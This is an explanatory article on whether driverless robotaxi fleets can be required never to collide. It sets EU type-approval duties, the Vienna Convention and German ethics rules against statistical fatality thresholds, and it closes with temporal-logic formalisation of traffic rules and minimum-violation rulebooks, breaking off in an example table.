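# Collision avoidance as a strict safety requirement for driverless vehicle fleets

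## What would it mean for a driverless fleet never to collide?

A driverless fleet is a set of vehicles that one operator runs on the same driving software, without human drivers. The best-known fleets are robotaxis, which carry paying passengers around cities. The news agency AFP, citing the International Energy Agency, put the number of robotaxis in China and the United States at 8,000 in 2025, more than double the year before. Lawmakers and engineers ask that these vehicles obey traffic rules and avoid collisions, and they often phrase the demand so that it applies at every moment and in all circumstances. No vehicle can meet that demand if it is taken literally. It can be interpreted in workable ways, but a vehicle can satisfy one interpretation while failing another.

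### The vocabulary of driving systems

The terms below follow the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as first published, which sets the European Union's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, without a human driver, within stated conditions. The task includes work on a scale of milliseconds, such as steering within a lane or braking for a hazard, and work on a scale of seconds, such as choosing a lane or judging whether a gap is big enough, but not choosing the destination. A remote operator may ask the vehicle to stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but may not drive the vehicle.

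The stated conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times for which the makers designed the system. One robotaxi's ODD might be the streets of a single city in anything short of heavy snow. When the vehicle cannot keep driving, for example because a sensor has failed or fog has closed in, the ADS performs a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring it to a safe stop. The Commission says only that the stopped state "reduces the risk of a crash", and other people can still drive into a halted car.

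Researchers who train driving software use a second set of terms, from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software improves by trial and error. Pony AI, a Chinese robotaxi company, says in its quarterly results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), that it trains its driving software this way in simulated traffic, after an earlier stage that builds basic driving skills. The definitions below come from *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023). A single car approaching a pedestrian crossing serves as the example.

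The state is everything about the car and its surroundings that matters for what happens next. Here the car is 30 metres from the crossing and moving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the road is dry, and a pedestrian is walking towards the kerb. An action is what the car does in the next short time step, such as braking, holding its speed or steering a little. The policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that maps what the car observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. The next state depends on the action and on things outside the car's control, such as whether the pedestrian waits or steps out, so each possible next state has a probability.

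The reward is a number that scores each step for driving well, for instance for making progress without jolting the passenger. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy that scores well on this total may be a dangerous one. As Zhao and colleagues point out, software that controls a car may earn a high reward by driving fast, and thereby raise the chance of hitting somebody.

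Designers therefore record harm in a separate number, the cost. At the crossing, the cost of a step might be 1 if the car touches the pedestrian or fails to give way, and 0 otherwise. Keeping the two numbers separate prevents minutes saved from offsetting a collision. Designers must still decide how strict the limit on cost should be. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a car can break the rule at particular steps while its total cost for the trip stays within the limit.

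A further difficulty is that a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. Suppose the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From 10 metres per second it needs 10 metres to stop, so at 30 metres from the crossing it has plenty of room. But if it holds its speed until it is 8 metres away and the pedestrian steps out at that moment, full braking still brings it onto the crossing at about 4.5 metres per second. If there is no room to steer around the pedestrian, and the pedestrian does not get clear, a collision is certain. Engineers call this an inevitable collision state, meaning that no collision has occurred yet but no available action can prevent one. The mistake was to keep the same speed with less than 10 metres left, before anything had visibly gone wrong.

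### Three readings of the requirement

"Avoid collisions under all circumstances" can mean at least three things. They are easiest to compare by what each assumes about everything the vehicle does not control, such as other drivers, pedestrians and ice on the road.

- (a) No collision of any kind happens, whatever the rest of the world does.
- (b) The vehicle never causes a collision, and never enters a state from which it cannot avoid one, provided that the rest of the world stays within stated assumptions.
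- (c) Collisions happen, in traffic as it actually is, less often than some threshold per mile or per hour.

No controller can satisfy reading (a). For example, suppose a car is waiting at a red light, with vehicles in the lanes on both sides. Another car approaches from behind at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its driver is looking at a phone and is 20 metres away, not braking. Even if the road ahead is empty and the waiting car can pull away at once at 3 metres per second squared, the gap after $t$ seconds is $20-15t+1.5t^2$ metres, which reaches zero after about 1.6 seconds. To escape, the waiting car would have needed an initial gap of more than 37.5 metres. Pulling away lowers the impact speed from 15 to about 10 metres per second, which is worth having, but the car cannot do this if there is a queue in front.

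Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, made the same point with a moving car surrounded by other cars on a highway. They call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time, and observe that the surrounded car has no such action. Any highway with more than two lanes produces such positions, so banning them, they write, "amounts to staying in the parking lot". People also hit parked cars, so even this would not rule out collisions.

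In learned control, Zhao and colleagues class collision avoidance as a constraint on each state, one that depends on neither history nor chance. This describes the test correctly, since the positions of two vehicles at a given moment determine whether they are touching. But a policy may be unable to pass the test at every step of every trip, because the next state depends partly on other people. If there is any chance that the driver behind will fail to brake, a rule of zero contact at every step excludes every policy, even the best. A strict requirement can therefore be used to distinguish good driving from bad only under stated assumptions.

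Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, take reading (b). They want a vehicle that is never part of the cause of an accident and that can also make up for the reasonable mistakes of others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns this aim into required distances and responses. For example, a following car keeps enough distance to stop in time as long as the car ahead brakes no harder than a stated maximum. If the car ahead brakes harder, the proof no longer applies and the cars may crash. The assumptions therefore also determine who is to blame, which is one reason the three want regulators to set the numbers. If the designer allowed for unlimited braking by the car ahead, the following car would have to treat every vehicle in front as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible.

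Control theorists work with reading (b). They usually define a safe set, a set of permitted states that the controller can always keep the vehicle inside, and check each action before the vehicle carries it out. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) applies this method to several vehicles together. Each safety requirement has a margin, a number that is negative when the vehicles violate the requirement, and the safe set consists of the joint states at which no margin is negative. A trained policy proposes controls for all the vehicles, and a safety filter replaces them where necessary with controls that keep the joint state in the set. The result is a theorem about a model of the vehicles, with limits on their acceleration and steering, so it holds on the street only to the extent that the model is accurate there.

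The model can be wrong about the car itself as well as about other drivers. The brakes may be worn, or the sensors may miss a pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues separate functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the driving decisions are safe when everything works. Either kind of failure can cause a collision on its own, so a proof that the decisions are safe does not rule out a crash caused by a failed camera.

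Reading (c) can be tested statistically, given a threshold and a great deal of driving, without a theory of blame or a model of the brakes. The law sets such thresholds by comparison with human drivers. The Commission defines unreasonable risk as risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Global rules that countries approved in June 2026, but that are not yet in force, require driving at least as good as a competent human's (UN News, 2026).

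Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take one fatal accident per million hours as a round figure for human drivers. At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles. A clean record of that length is weak evidence that a system is safer than human drivers, because a system with exactly the human rate has about a 37 percent chance of achieving it, since $(1-p)^{1/p}$ is close to $1/e$ when $p$ is small. It takes about three million hours, or 90 million miles, to bring that chance down to 5 percent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand a rate a thousand times lower than the human one, which would raise the 30 million miles to 30 billion. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven over 200 million miles autonomously, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. That is enough to provide some evidence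 about fatal accidents at the human rate, but less than one percent of the distance the stricter target requires. Minor collisions are far more common, so evidence about them builds up much sooner.

The harm a threshold allows also grows in proportion to the distance driven. 杨 (2026) reported in *百度Q3财报* that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, covered about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026. That is about 700,000 hours of driving at 30 miles per hour. A fleet that drove this much at the round human figure would have about 0.7 fatal accidents a quarter on average, and would still be no worse than people under reading (c).

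The two workable readings are that the fleet causes no collisions and that its collision rate is low, and neither implies the other. Drivers who follow too closely will keep running into a robotaxi that brakes firmly, though within the assumed limits, for every drifting plastic bag. The robotaxi causes none of these collisions under the usual rule that the rear driver is responsible, but its collision rate is very high. Another fleet might have a far better record than human drivers, with its few crashes all coming from one error, such as failing to recognise a certain kind of trailer. That fleet has a low collision rate, but it causes the crashes it has and will keep causing them until somebody changes the software.

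### From one vehicle to a fleet

The trailer example could not arise in quite the same form among human drivers, because their bad habits are mostly their own. In a fleet, a software fault is present in every vehicle, and fleets are now large. Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year. Tesla had 1,556 vehicles on the Texas register of automated vehicles on 25 November, by Tesla Mag's count in *822 Cybercab contre 734 Model Y*, though a registered car is not necessarily carrying riders.

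Suppose a fault appears only in a situation that comes up once in 10,000 hours of driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would encounter it about once in 27 years. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each on the road for ten hours a day, would encounter it four times a day, so the fault's rarity would do very little to protect the operator.

The same uniformity also has advantages. Under the Commission's rules, approval authorities can assess vehicles by type, because vehicles of one type share the essential design of their ADS, and an operator can pool the miles of all its cars as if one driver had driven them. One update can also repair every car, and a robotaxi recall is often just such an update. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that after a change to a single line of the planning software, the count of miles has to start again, because the old miles cannot show whether the change has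 introduced a new failure. An engineer might reasonably be less strict and carry over some confidence from one version to the next, but how much is hard to say and cannot be calculated using the arithmetic of reading (c).

Vehicles in a fleet also meet each other. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's breakdown of Waymo's cars by city: over 1,200 in a service area of more than 860 square kilometres around San Francisco, and over 900 in more than 310 square kilometres of Los Angeles, or very roughly three per square kilometre. At such densities, reading (b)'s assumptions about "others" are partly assumptions about the operator's own software. This should help, since the operator knows how the other car's policy works. But it also means that both cars can make the same mistake at once, and they collide if each assumes the other will give way.

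If two vehicles each wait for the other, neither moves. *ReCoDe* (2025), a paper on coordinating groups of robots and vehicles, gives the example of a street where some vehicles are heading up and others down. Hand-written constraints can keep them from colliding, but typically do nothing about congestion or vehicles that block each other. Two robotaxis stopped nose to nose violate no collision constraint, and neither does a group that has stopped in the middle of a junction after minimal risk manoeuvres.

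## Why are collision avoidance and traffic rules written as duties?

Two robotaxis that block each other have avoided a collision but may well be breaking the rule against obstructing traffic. Lawmakers mostly write both collision avoidance and compliance with traffic rules as duties. A duty specifies what the vehicle must do on each occasion, without an allowed failure rate. Regulators could instead have set a maximum number of collisions and red-light violations per million kilometres and let manufacturers decide how to stay below it. The European Union uses both forms in a single regulation, so its rules are useful for examining what the duties are for.

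### The duties in European law

The European Commission lists its performance requirements for driverless vehicles in Annex II of the 2022 regulation. Under point 1.3, the automated driving system (ADS) must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. Under point 2.1.1, it must detect the risk of hitting another road user or a sudden obstacle, such as lost cargo, and must brake or steer to avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions". Neither point sets a permitted number or percentage of failures.

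Two prohibitions cover situations in which somebody's life is at risk whatever the vehicle does. Point 2.1.1.1 bans weighting people by personal characteristics, so the ADS may not choose to hit an old man rather than a young one. Point 2.1.1.2 bans ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its passengers. A maker can largely obey these prohibitions by leaving such rankings out of the software, although a trained neural network might pick up a preference that nobody intended. But no maker can promise to avoid every collision, because that also depends on other people.

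The Commission therefore attaches conditions to the collision duty in Annex III. Suppose another car cuts in ahead. The time to collision is the gap between the two cars divided by the speed at which it is closing. The ADS must avoid a crash if, at the moment of the cut-in, this time is longer than

$$\frac{v_{\mathrm{rel}}}{2\beta}+\rho+\frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $v_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is the braking (6 metres per second squared for an ordinary car), $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. The first term is the braking distance, $v_{\mathrm{rel}}^2/2\beta$, divided by the closing speed. Half of $\tau$ comes on top because the brakes are partly working while the force builds up.

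At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the threshold is 1.41 seconds, or a gap of about 19.5 metres. If the other car cuts in only 1.2 seconds from a collision, the same braking still leaves an impact at about 6 metres per second (21 km/h), but the maker has not breached the duty. The duty also does not apply if the other car was visible for less than 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

The Commission sets similar conditions for pedestrians. On urban and rural roads, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the ADS can hit them and still comply, as long as it reduces its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

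The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but did not change Annex II or the definition of unreasonable risk. Its main addition is a set of rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 km/h. The car must avoid "all collisions" with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or lie in its path. Of all the duties in the regulation, this comes closest to a ban on collisions regardless of what other people do, and low speed makes it plausible. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 6 metres to stop from 30 km/h and about 65 centimetres from 10 km/h, plus the distance it covers before the brakes act. The duty covers only what is in the direction of driving, so another driver can still reverse into the car.

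On the open road, much depends on the words "reasonably foreseeable", which the Commission does not define. Its research centre publishes guidance on the regulation, but neither *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) nor an addendum on testing with the same title (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives any on this part of Annex II. In a passage on test scenarios, the 2024 document describes a scale for another car's braking, from what one would expect in the traffic to the extremely unlikely, such as a sudden cut-in followed by full braking on a clear, fast road. It does not set the point on the scale beyond which a maker may stop planning for such braking.

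### Older duties on human drivers

Traffic rules were written as duties before driverless vehicles existed. In many countries they follow the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, whose member states undertake to make their own rules conform to it in substance. Article 13 requires drivers to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances", to be able to stop within the distance they can see and short of any foreseeable obstruction, and to keep far enough back to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes. These duties are less absolute than "in all circumstances" suggests, because the purpose of control is "due and proper care" and an obstruction has to be foreseeable.

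Most of these duties apply well before a crash. A driver approaching a pedestrian crossing that has no traffic lights must go slowly enough not to endanger anyone using it or about to use it. The car in the earlier example kept its speed up too close to the crossing, and a human driver who did the same would have broken this rule before the pedestrian stepped out. In effect, the law restricts the states a vehicle may pass through as it approaches the crossing, even if nobody steps out.

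The convention also asks drivers to take extra care around children, elderly people and disabled people. This doesn't conflict with the European ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, because the two rules apply at different times. A vehicle should slow down near a school because children run into the road, but if it then has to hit one of two people, it may not use their ages to choose.

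All these duties fall on a driver, and Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have one. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021) gives the text of a newer Article 34 bis. This article treats the requirement as met while a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with national technical rules and national law on its operation. It applies only within the country concerned and leaves open who is responsible for the driver's duties when no person is driving. The United Nations' register entry for the *Convention on Road Traffic* dates the amendment's acceptance to January 2022. The entry lists 91 parties to the convention, but not the United States or China, where the big robotaxi fleets are based.

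### Reasons for duties, and how far they reach

A robotaxi that runs late can make up the time on its next trip, but a death can't be undone, and the person who died can't be compensated. A designer who combines deaths and delays into one score has to decide how many minutes of delay count as much as one death. The vehicle will then learn in training to accept a higher risk of killing someone whenever the time saved is enough to improve the score.

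Germany's Ethics Commission, a government panel of lawyers, philosophers, engineers and car-industry executives, wanted to rule out such trades. Its 2017 report, *Automated and Connected Driving*, sets out 20 rules that guide lawmakers but are not law. Rule 7 requires vehicles to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The panel knew that the rule could lead to bad results, since damage to a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and other damage might bring down a city's power grid. It kept the rule because software could follow it and it would work in most cases.

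Irreversibility is a good reason to put life ahead of other goods, but a poor reason to require zero risk, which no vehicle on the road could achieve. The Ethics Commission wants accidents prevented wherever practically possible, but does not regard technically unavoidable risks as an obstacle to automated driving if the overall balance of risks is positive.

Consent gives a stronger argument for writing the rule as a duty. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a cyclist next to it has neither agreed to the risk nor benefited from the ride. Under rule 9 of the German code, people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who do not. The panel drew on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this treats the people sacrificed as mere instruments.

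One can reply that the cyclist also benefits if robotaxis make the streets safer, and so has reason to agree. The panel compared this with vaccination, which may be in everyone's interest even though it harms a few people, as long as nobody knows beforehand who they will be. It thought a maker might likewise be justified in programming vehicles to keep the number of victims low, provided that this reduces the risk equally for every road user.

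Suppose that human-driven taxis in a city kill eight car occupants and two cyclists a year, and that the robotaxis that replace them kill two occupants and four cyclists. Total deaths fall from ten to six, but the risk to cyclists doubles. The lower total doesn't justify this to the cyclists, because they bear more risk while other people become safer. A duty that the operator owes to each road user at least gives the cyclists grounds for complaint.

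Other people also rely on the rules to predict what a vehicle will do. The *Convention on Road Traffic* sets uniform rules to make roads safer, and it defines giving way as a duty not to continue if doing so might force other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. A driver with a green light can therefore cross a junction at 50 km/h without studying every car on the side road. If robotaxis ran red lights whenever their software estimated that the junction was clear, they might hit very few people, but everyone else would have to start checking for them, and the signal would be much less useful.

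Rare failures to comply also add up over many encounters. If a pedestrian crosses in front of ten cars a day and each gives way 99.9 percent of the time, she will meet one that does not about once every hundred days.

This argument works best for rules that coordinate people, such as signals, priority and which side of the road to drive on. It is much weaker for a full stop at an empty junction with a clear view. People also base their predictions on how others usually drive. Where most drivers go a little over the limit, a car that keeps to it exactly may surprise them. The convention also forbids driving abnormally slowly without proper cause and braking abruptly without a safety reason. Predictability is therefore a reason to follow the rules consistently, but it does not settle what a vehicle should do when two rules conflict.

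Another reason is that courts usually judge negligence one occasion at a time. A driver who runs over a child while reading a message cannot defend herself by pointing to thirty years of careful driving, because the court asks whether she took reasonable care that afternoon. If software is to be answerable in a similar way, the law needs a standard that applies to single occasions. A collision rate cannot settle whether a particular car should have braked for a particular child. But the standard in negligence is reasonable care, so this argument supports a duty to drive well but not a ban on every collision.

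The argument also changes when there is no driver to sue. The Ethics Commission expects accountability to pass to makers and operators under the principles of product liability. A court may then have to ask whether the design was reasonable, and the whole fleet's record could well be relevant. The Commission compares this to airbags. If an airbag inflates wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect to minimise such risks.

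A last reason is specific to fleets. If the software lets a car pass a crossing without slowing down, someone has made that decision for every vehicle, whereas a human driver who fails to slow down has had a lapse. Suppose that designers let the cars hold their speed at a crossing whenever the estimated chance of someone stepping out is below 1 in 100,000. If the estimates are right, a fleet that passes two million crossings a day could still encounter up to 20 people stepping out each day. Because the operator knows roughly how many people it will endanger, though not who they are, it is hard to call a resulting collision an accident.

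A rule written as a duty still depends on chosen numbers. The European cut-in rule, for example, uses braking of 6 metres per second squared and 0.72 seconds of visibility, and with enough traffic data somebody could estimate how many people each choice will leave unprotected. But under a duty, the regulator chooses these numbers in a published text that others can dispute, and the operator cannot quietly relax them to shorten its trips.

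### The death rate that the same regulation accepts

Despite these reasons, the European Commission also added a comparative standard, which defines unreasonable risk relative to manual driving. Under point 7.1.1 of Annex II, the maker sets its own criteria for acceptable residual risk, but must take account of any available accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation for new systems, based on accidents with buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU.

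That sounds like almost nothing, but a fleet runs for many hours. For 3,000 vehicles that each drive 20 hours a day,

$$3{,}000\times 20\times 365 = 21.9\ \text{million hours a year},$$

$$21.9\times 10^{6}\times 10^{-7}\approx 2.2\ \text{expected deaths a year}.$$

If deaths occur independently at this rate, the chance of a year without any is $e^{-2.19}$, or about 11 percent. At the same rate, the 20,000-vehicle fleet that Waymo plans would have nearly 15 deaths a year. The rate is still strict by some standards, since it is a tenth of the round figure for human drivers that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used. At that human rate, the fleet of 3,000 would have about 22 fatal accidents a year.

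Such fleets are still some way off in Europe. Apart from valet parking, makers can get approval for driverless vehicles only under a small-series scheme. According to the European Commission, the scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year, so a fleet of 3,000 vehicles of one type would take at least two years to register.

The figure is a non-binding example in 2024 guidance by Ciuffo and colleagues, who say that a maker may instead count deaths per kilometre or per trip, or use injuries or collisions. The comparison should be with a similar service, so a robotaxi is compared with taxis and a driverless shuttle with buses. Because general accident data include both careful and careless drivers, they suggest that a maker could set a more ambitious threshold to compensate. The global rules of June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as UN Regulation No. 185, and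 the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 use a similar benchmark.

The German panel had already combined the two kinds of standard. Its members classed killing by an automated vehicle as wrong without exception. They also held that a state may license these vehicles if they cause less harm than human drivers, although they knew that some accidents would still happen.

### How a duty and a rate fit together

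These positions would contradict each other if the rate were an allowance, so that an operator with one death by October had another one or so in hand. But the rate is a forecast of what happens when the maker has tried to fulfil every duty. One can write the expected number of deaths per hour as

$$\lambda=\lambda_{\text{outside}}+\lambda_{\text{breach}},$$

where $\lambda_{\text{outside}}$ comes from events that the duties do not cover, such as a car that cuts in too late for anyone to brake, and $\lambda_{\text{breach}}$ comes from occasions on which the vehicle should have avoided the collision and failed. The duties require $\lambda_{\text{breach}}$ to be zero. The rate limits the sum, and so covers deaths for which nobody is at fault as well as the failures that remain in spite of the maker's efforts.

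Ciuffo and colleagues explain the regulation in a similar way. They group most of Annex II with the minimum traffic scenarios of Annex III as explicit requirements, and the maker has to demonstrate that the system meets them. They treat residual risk separately, as the risk from unusual conditions in which no requirement applies or the system fails to meet one. In some of these conditions, a collision may be unavoidable. The maker estimates this risk and compares it with the threshold. The estimate is difficult because the relevant cases are rare and differ in kind (a failed part, a hacked system, a misread scene), and Ciuffo and colleagues warn that adding up the separate risks can lead to wrong conclusions.

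The European Commission also limits how far a maker can offset increased risk to some people with reduced risk to others. The maker must show that the ADS does not increase risk compared with manual driving, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The imaginary fleet that doubled the risk to cyclists should fail if encounters with cyclists count as a separate scenario. It might pass if the maker defined the scenarios so broadly that cyclists and car occupants shared one.

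### Where they pull apart

A fleet can meet the rate while breaching its duties. Its vehicles might illegally pass stopped school buses, as some robotaxis have, and go for years without hurting a child. Each pass would still be a traffic violation even if it caused no deaths, and parents who have taught their children to rely on the stopped bus will see it as one. The approval authority checks compliance with traffic rules in real driving, but it does so by sampling the maker's evidence and running its own tests, according to the 2025 addendum by Ciuffo and colleagues. These checks would probably miss a violation that occurs once in 10,000 trips.

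The reverse can happen on a street lined with parked vans, where pedestrians often step out from between them. A robotaxi that brakes from 50 to 30 km/h before each impact has done what the European rule for hidden pedestrians demands. If it does this every month, its injury rate will be far worse than that of taxi drivers who know the street and take it at 25. The specific duty is met each time, and it takes the comparison with human drivers to expose the problem. (The general duty to drive at a safe speed ought to expose it too, but somebody then has to decide what speed is safe, and the record of careful drivers is the obvious evidence.)

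A rate is also little help in deciding who suffers when harm is unavoidable. The German panel forbade sacrificing one person to save several others. It was less sure about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the vehicle can only affect how many of them die. Saving as many as possible seemed reasonable, but the members reached no full consensus and asked for more research.

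The hardest conflict is over when to allow a fleet on the road. Suppose that a fleet would cause 2.2 deaths a year where human drivers would cause five, but its software is known to break one traffic rule occasionally. Keeping the fleet off the road until the maker repairs the fault would lead to an average of 2.8 more deaths for each year of delay. The Ethics Commission recognised this problem, and wrote in rule 6 that introducing automated driving may be a moral requirement if it can prevent harm. But under the European regulation the maker must document both that the system is free of unreasonable risk and that it fulfils Annex II. The duty to obey traffic rules in point 1.3 has no exception for a vehicle that saves lives on balance, so the regulation, read literally, obliges the authority to refuse approval.

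## What should a vehicle do when traffic rules conflict?

A vehicle sometimes can't obey every traffic rule at once, but a law that refuses approval to any vehicle that breaks a rule assumes it always can. Suppose a van has broken down on a road with one lane in each direction and a solid line between them. A robotaxi behind it has too little room to pass within its own lane. The robotaxi can either cross the solid line, which the law forbids, or block the road until somebody tows the van away.

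Let $r_i(x)$ be the amount by which a plan $x$ breaks rule $i$, with zero meaning full compliance. To obey every rule, the robotaxi needs a plan for which

$$r_1(x)=r_2(x)=\dots=r_n(x)=0,$$

and it has no such plan. A planner that treats every rule as an absolute constraint therefore finds no solution. It could fall back on a minimal risk manoeuvre, but that is no help here, because the robotaxi is already standing still.

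The conflict is easy to miss if one checks the car moment by moment. The whole wait behind the van amounts to an obstruction, although no single second of it breaks a rule. To capture this, a rule has to refer to stretches of time as well as to single states.

### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for such statements. It adds operators to ordinary logic, chiefly "always" ($\mathbf{G}$), "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}$) and "until" ($\mathbf{U}$). With $\neg$ for "not", the two demands on the robotaxi are

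$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{over the line})\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbf{F}\,(\text{past the van}).$$

The car can satisfy either rule, but not both while the van stays where it is. "Until" is useful for precautions, such as waiting until the oncoming lane is clear.

The operators also differ in when a breach can be detected. *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) describes a method in which a checker can catch a broken "always" rule partway through a drive, but can judge an "eventually" rule only at the end of the period it is considering. Somebody therefore has to decide how long the robotaxi may wait before the wait counts as a failure.

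Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated a set of German motorway rules into formulas. They combined the national traffic regulation with the Vienna Convention, court decisions and legal advice, and restated each rule in plain language so that lawyers could check it. Their rule on following distance is, in simplified form,

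$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{vehicle ahead in lane}\wedge\neg\,\text{recent cut-in}\Rightarrow \text{gap}>d_{\text{safe}}\big).$$

In words, whenever another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, the gap must exceed a safe distance, except that a car has three seconds to restore the gap after somebody cuts in. The safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_p^2}{2a_p}+v\,t_d,$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the car's own speed and strongest braking, $v_p$ and $a_p$ are those of the vehicle ahead, and $t_d$ is the reaction time. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the car travels before it reacts.

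Maierhofer's team set the car's braking at 10 metres per second squared, the other vehicle's at 10.5 and the reaction time at 0.3 seconds. If both vehicles travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the safe distance is about 11 metres. If the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, the figure in the European cut-in rule, the safe distance rises to about 41 metres. The formula is exact, but its result depends heavily on values that the legal sentence does not give.

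Vague words in traffic rules also have to be defined with numbers. German law forbids drivers to brake abruptly without good reason. When no vehicle is ahead, Maierhofer and colleagues count braking as abrupt if it is harder than 2 metres per second squared. When there is one, they compare the car's braking with that vehicle's, and they accept harder braking if the gap is already too short. Their formula refers only to other vehicles, so a car that braked hard for a deer on an empty motorway would break the rule, although few people would say it braked without good reason.

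A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) deals with vagueness differently. The German rule requires a following distance that is "generally" large enough to stop, which leaves room for exceptions such as moving off in a queue. The paper gives one test for certain compliance and another for certain violation. The violation test applies only if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 metres per second. Cases that pass neither test remain open, as they would until a court decided them. This is more faithful to the law than a single threshold, but a planner still has to choose what to do in the open cases.

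Formal rules also let researchers measure how people drive. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles for several seconds each, nearly all from drone footage of German motorways. About 63 percent kept the safe distance, 78 percent kept to the speed limit, and only 37 percent obeyed every rule tested. The safe-distance test was lenient, because it assumed reaction times and braking that favored the drivers. Software that learns by imitating such drivers will learn their violations too. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) later extended the method to German junctions, where more rules apply at once.

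### Exceptions and rulebooks

One way to deal with a conflict is to write an exception into the rule. *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Manas and Paschke, 2023) does this for red lights. In its formula, a car at a red light must stop before the line unless it crosses to make way for an emergency vehicle behind it. A similar clause could let the robotaxi cross a solid line when a stationary vehicle blocks its lane and the oncoming lane is clear.

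This works for conflicts that somebody has foreseen. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) estimates that fully covering driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules form 19,900 pairs, and some conflicts involve three or more rules. Software might find many conflicts in advance, as *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes, but people would still have to resolve them.

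Censi's team, who worked at the driverless-car company nuTonomy, instead ranked the rules in what they call a rulebook. Each rule is a score for how badly a plan breaks it. If a speed-limit rule scores 1 for any speeding, the planner has no reason to limit the speeding once some is unavoidable. A better score is the time spent above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed.

A rulebook may leave some rules unranked relative to each other. Plan $x$ is at least as good as plan $y$ if, for every rule on which $x$ does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. If every rule is ranked relative to every other, this becomes lexicographic comparison, which compares plans on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Choosing the best plan in this way is called minimum-violation planning.

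The table applies it to the van example, with invented numbers. Its rules are ordered from most to least important, left to right. If the robotaxi gives the van full clearance, it goes 1.5 metres over the line for four seconds, which scores 6. If it squeezes past, it goes only 1 metre over the line but passes half a metre too close to the van, whose driver may be standing beside it.

| Plan | Impact speed (m/s) | Missing clearance (m) | Road still blocked (1 = yes) | Over the line (m × s) |
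|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out at once and hit an oncoming car | 6 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Wait for a gap, then squeeze past | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Stay behind the van | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait for a gap, then pass with full clearance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

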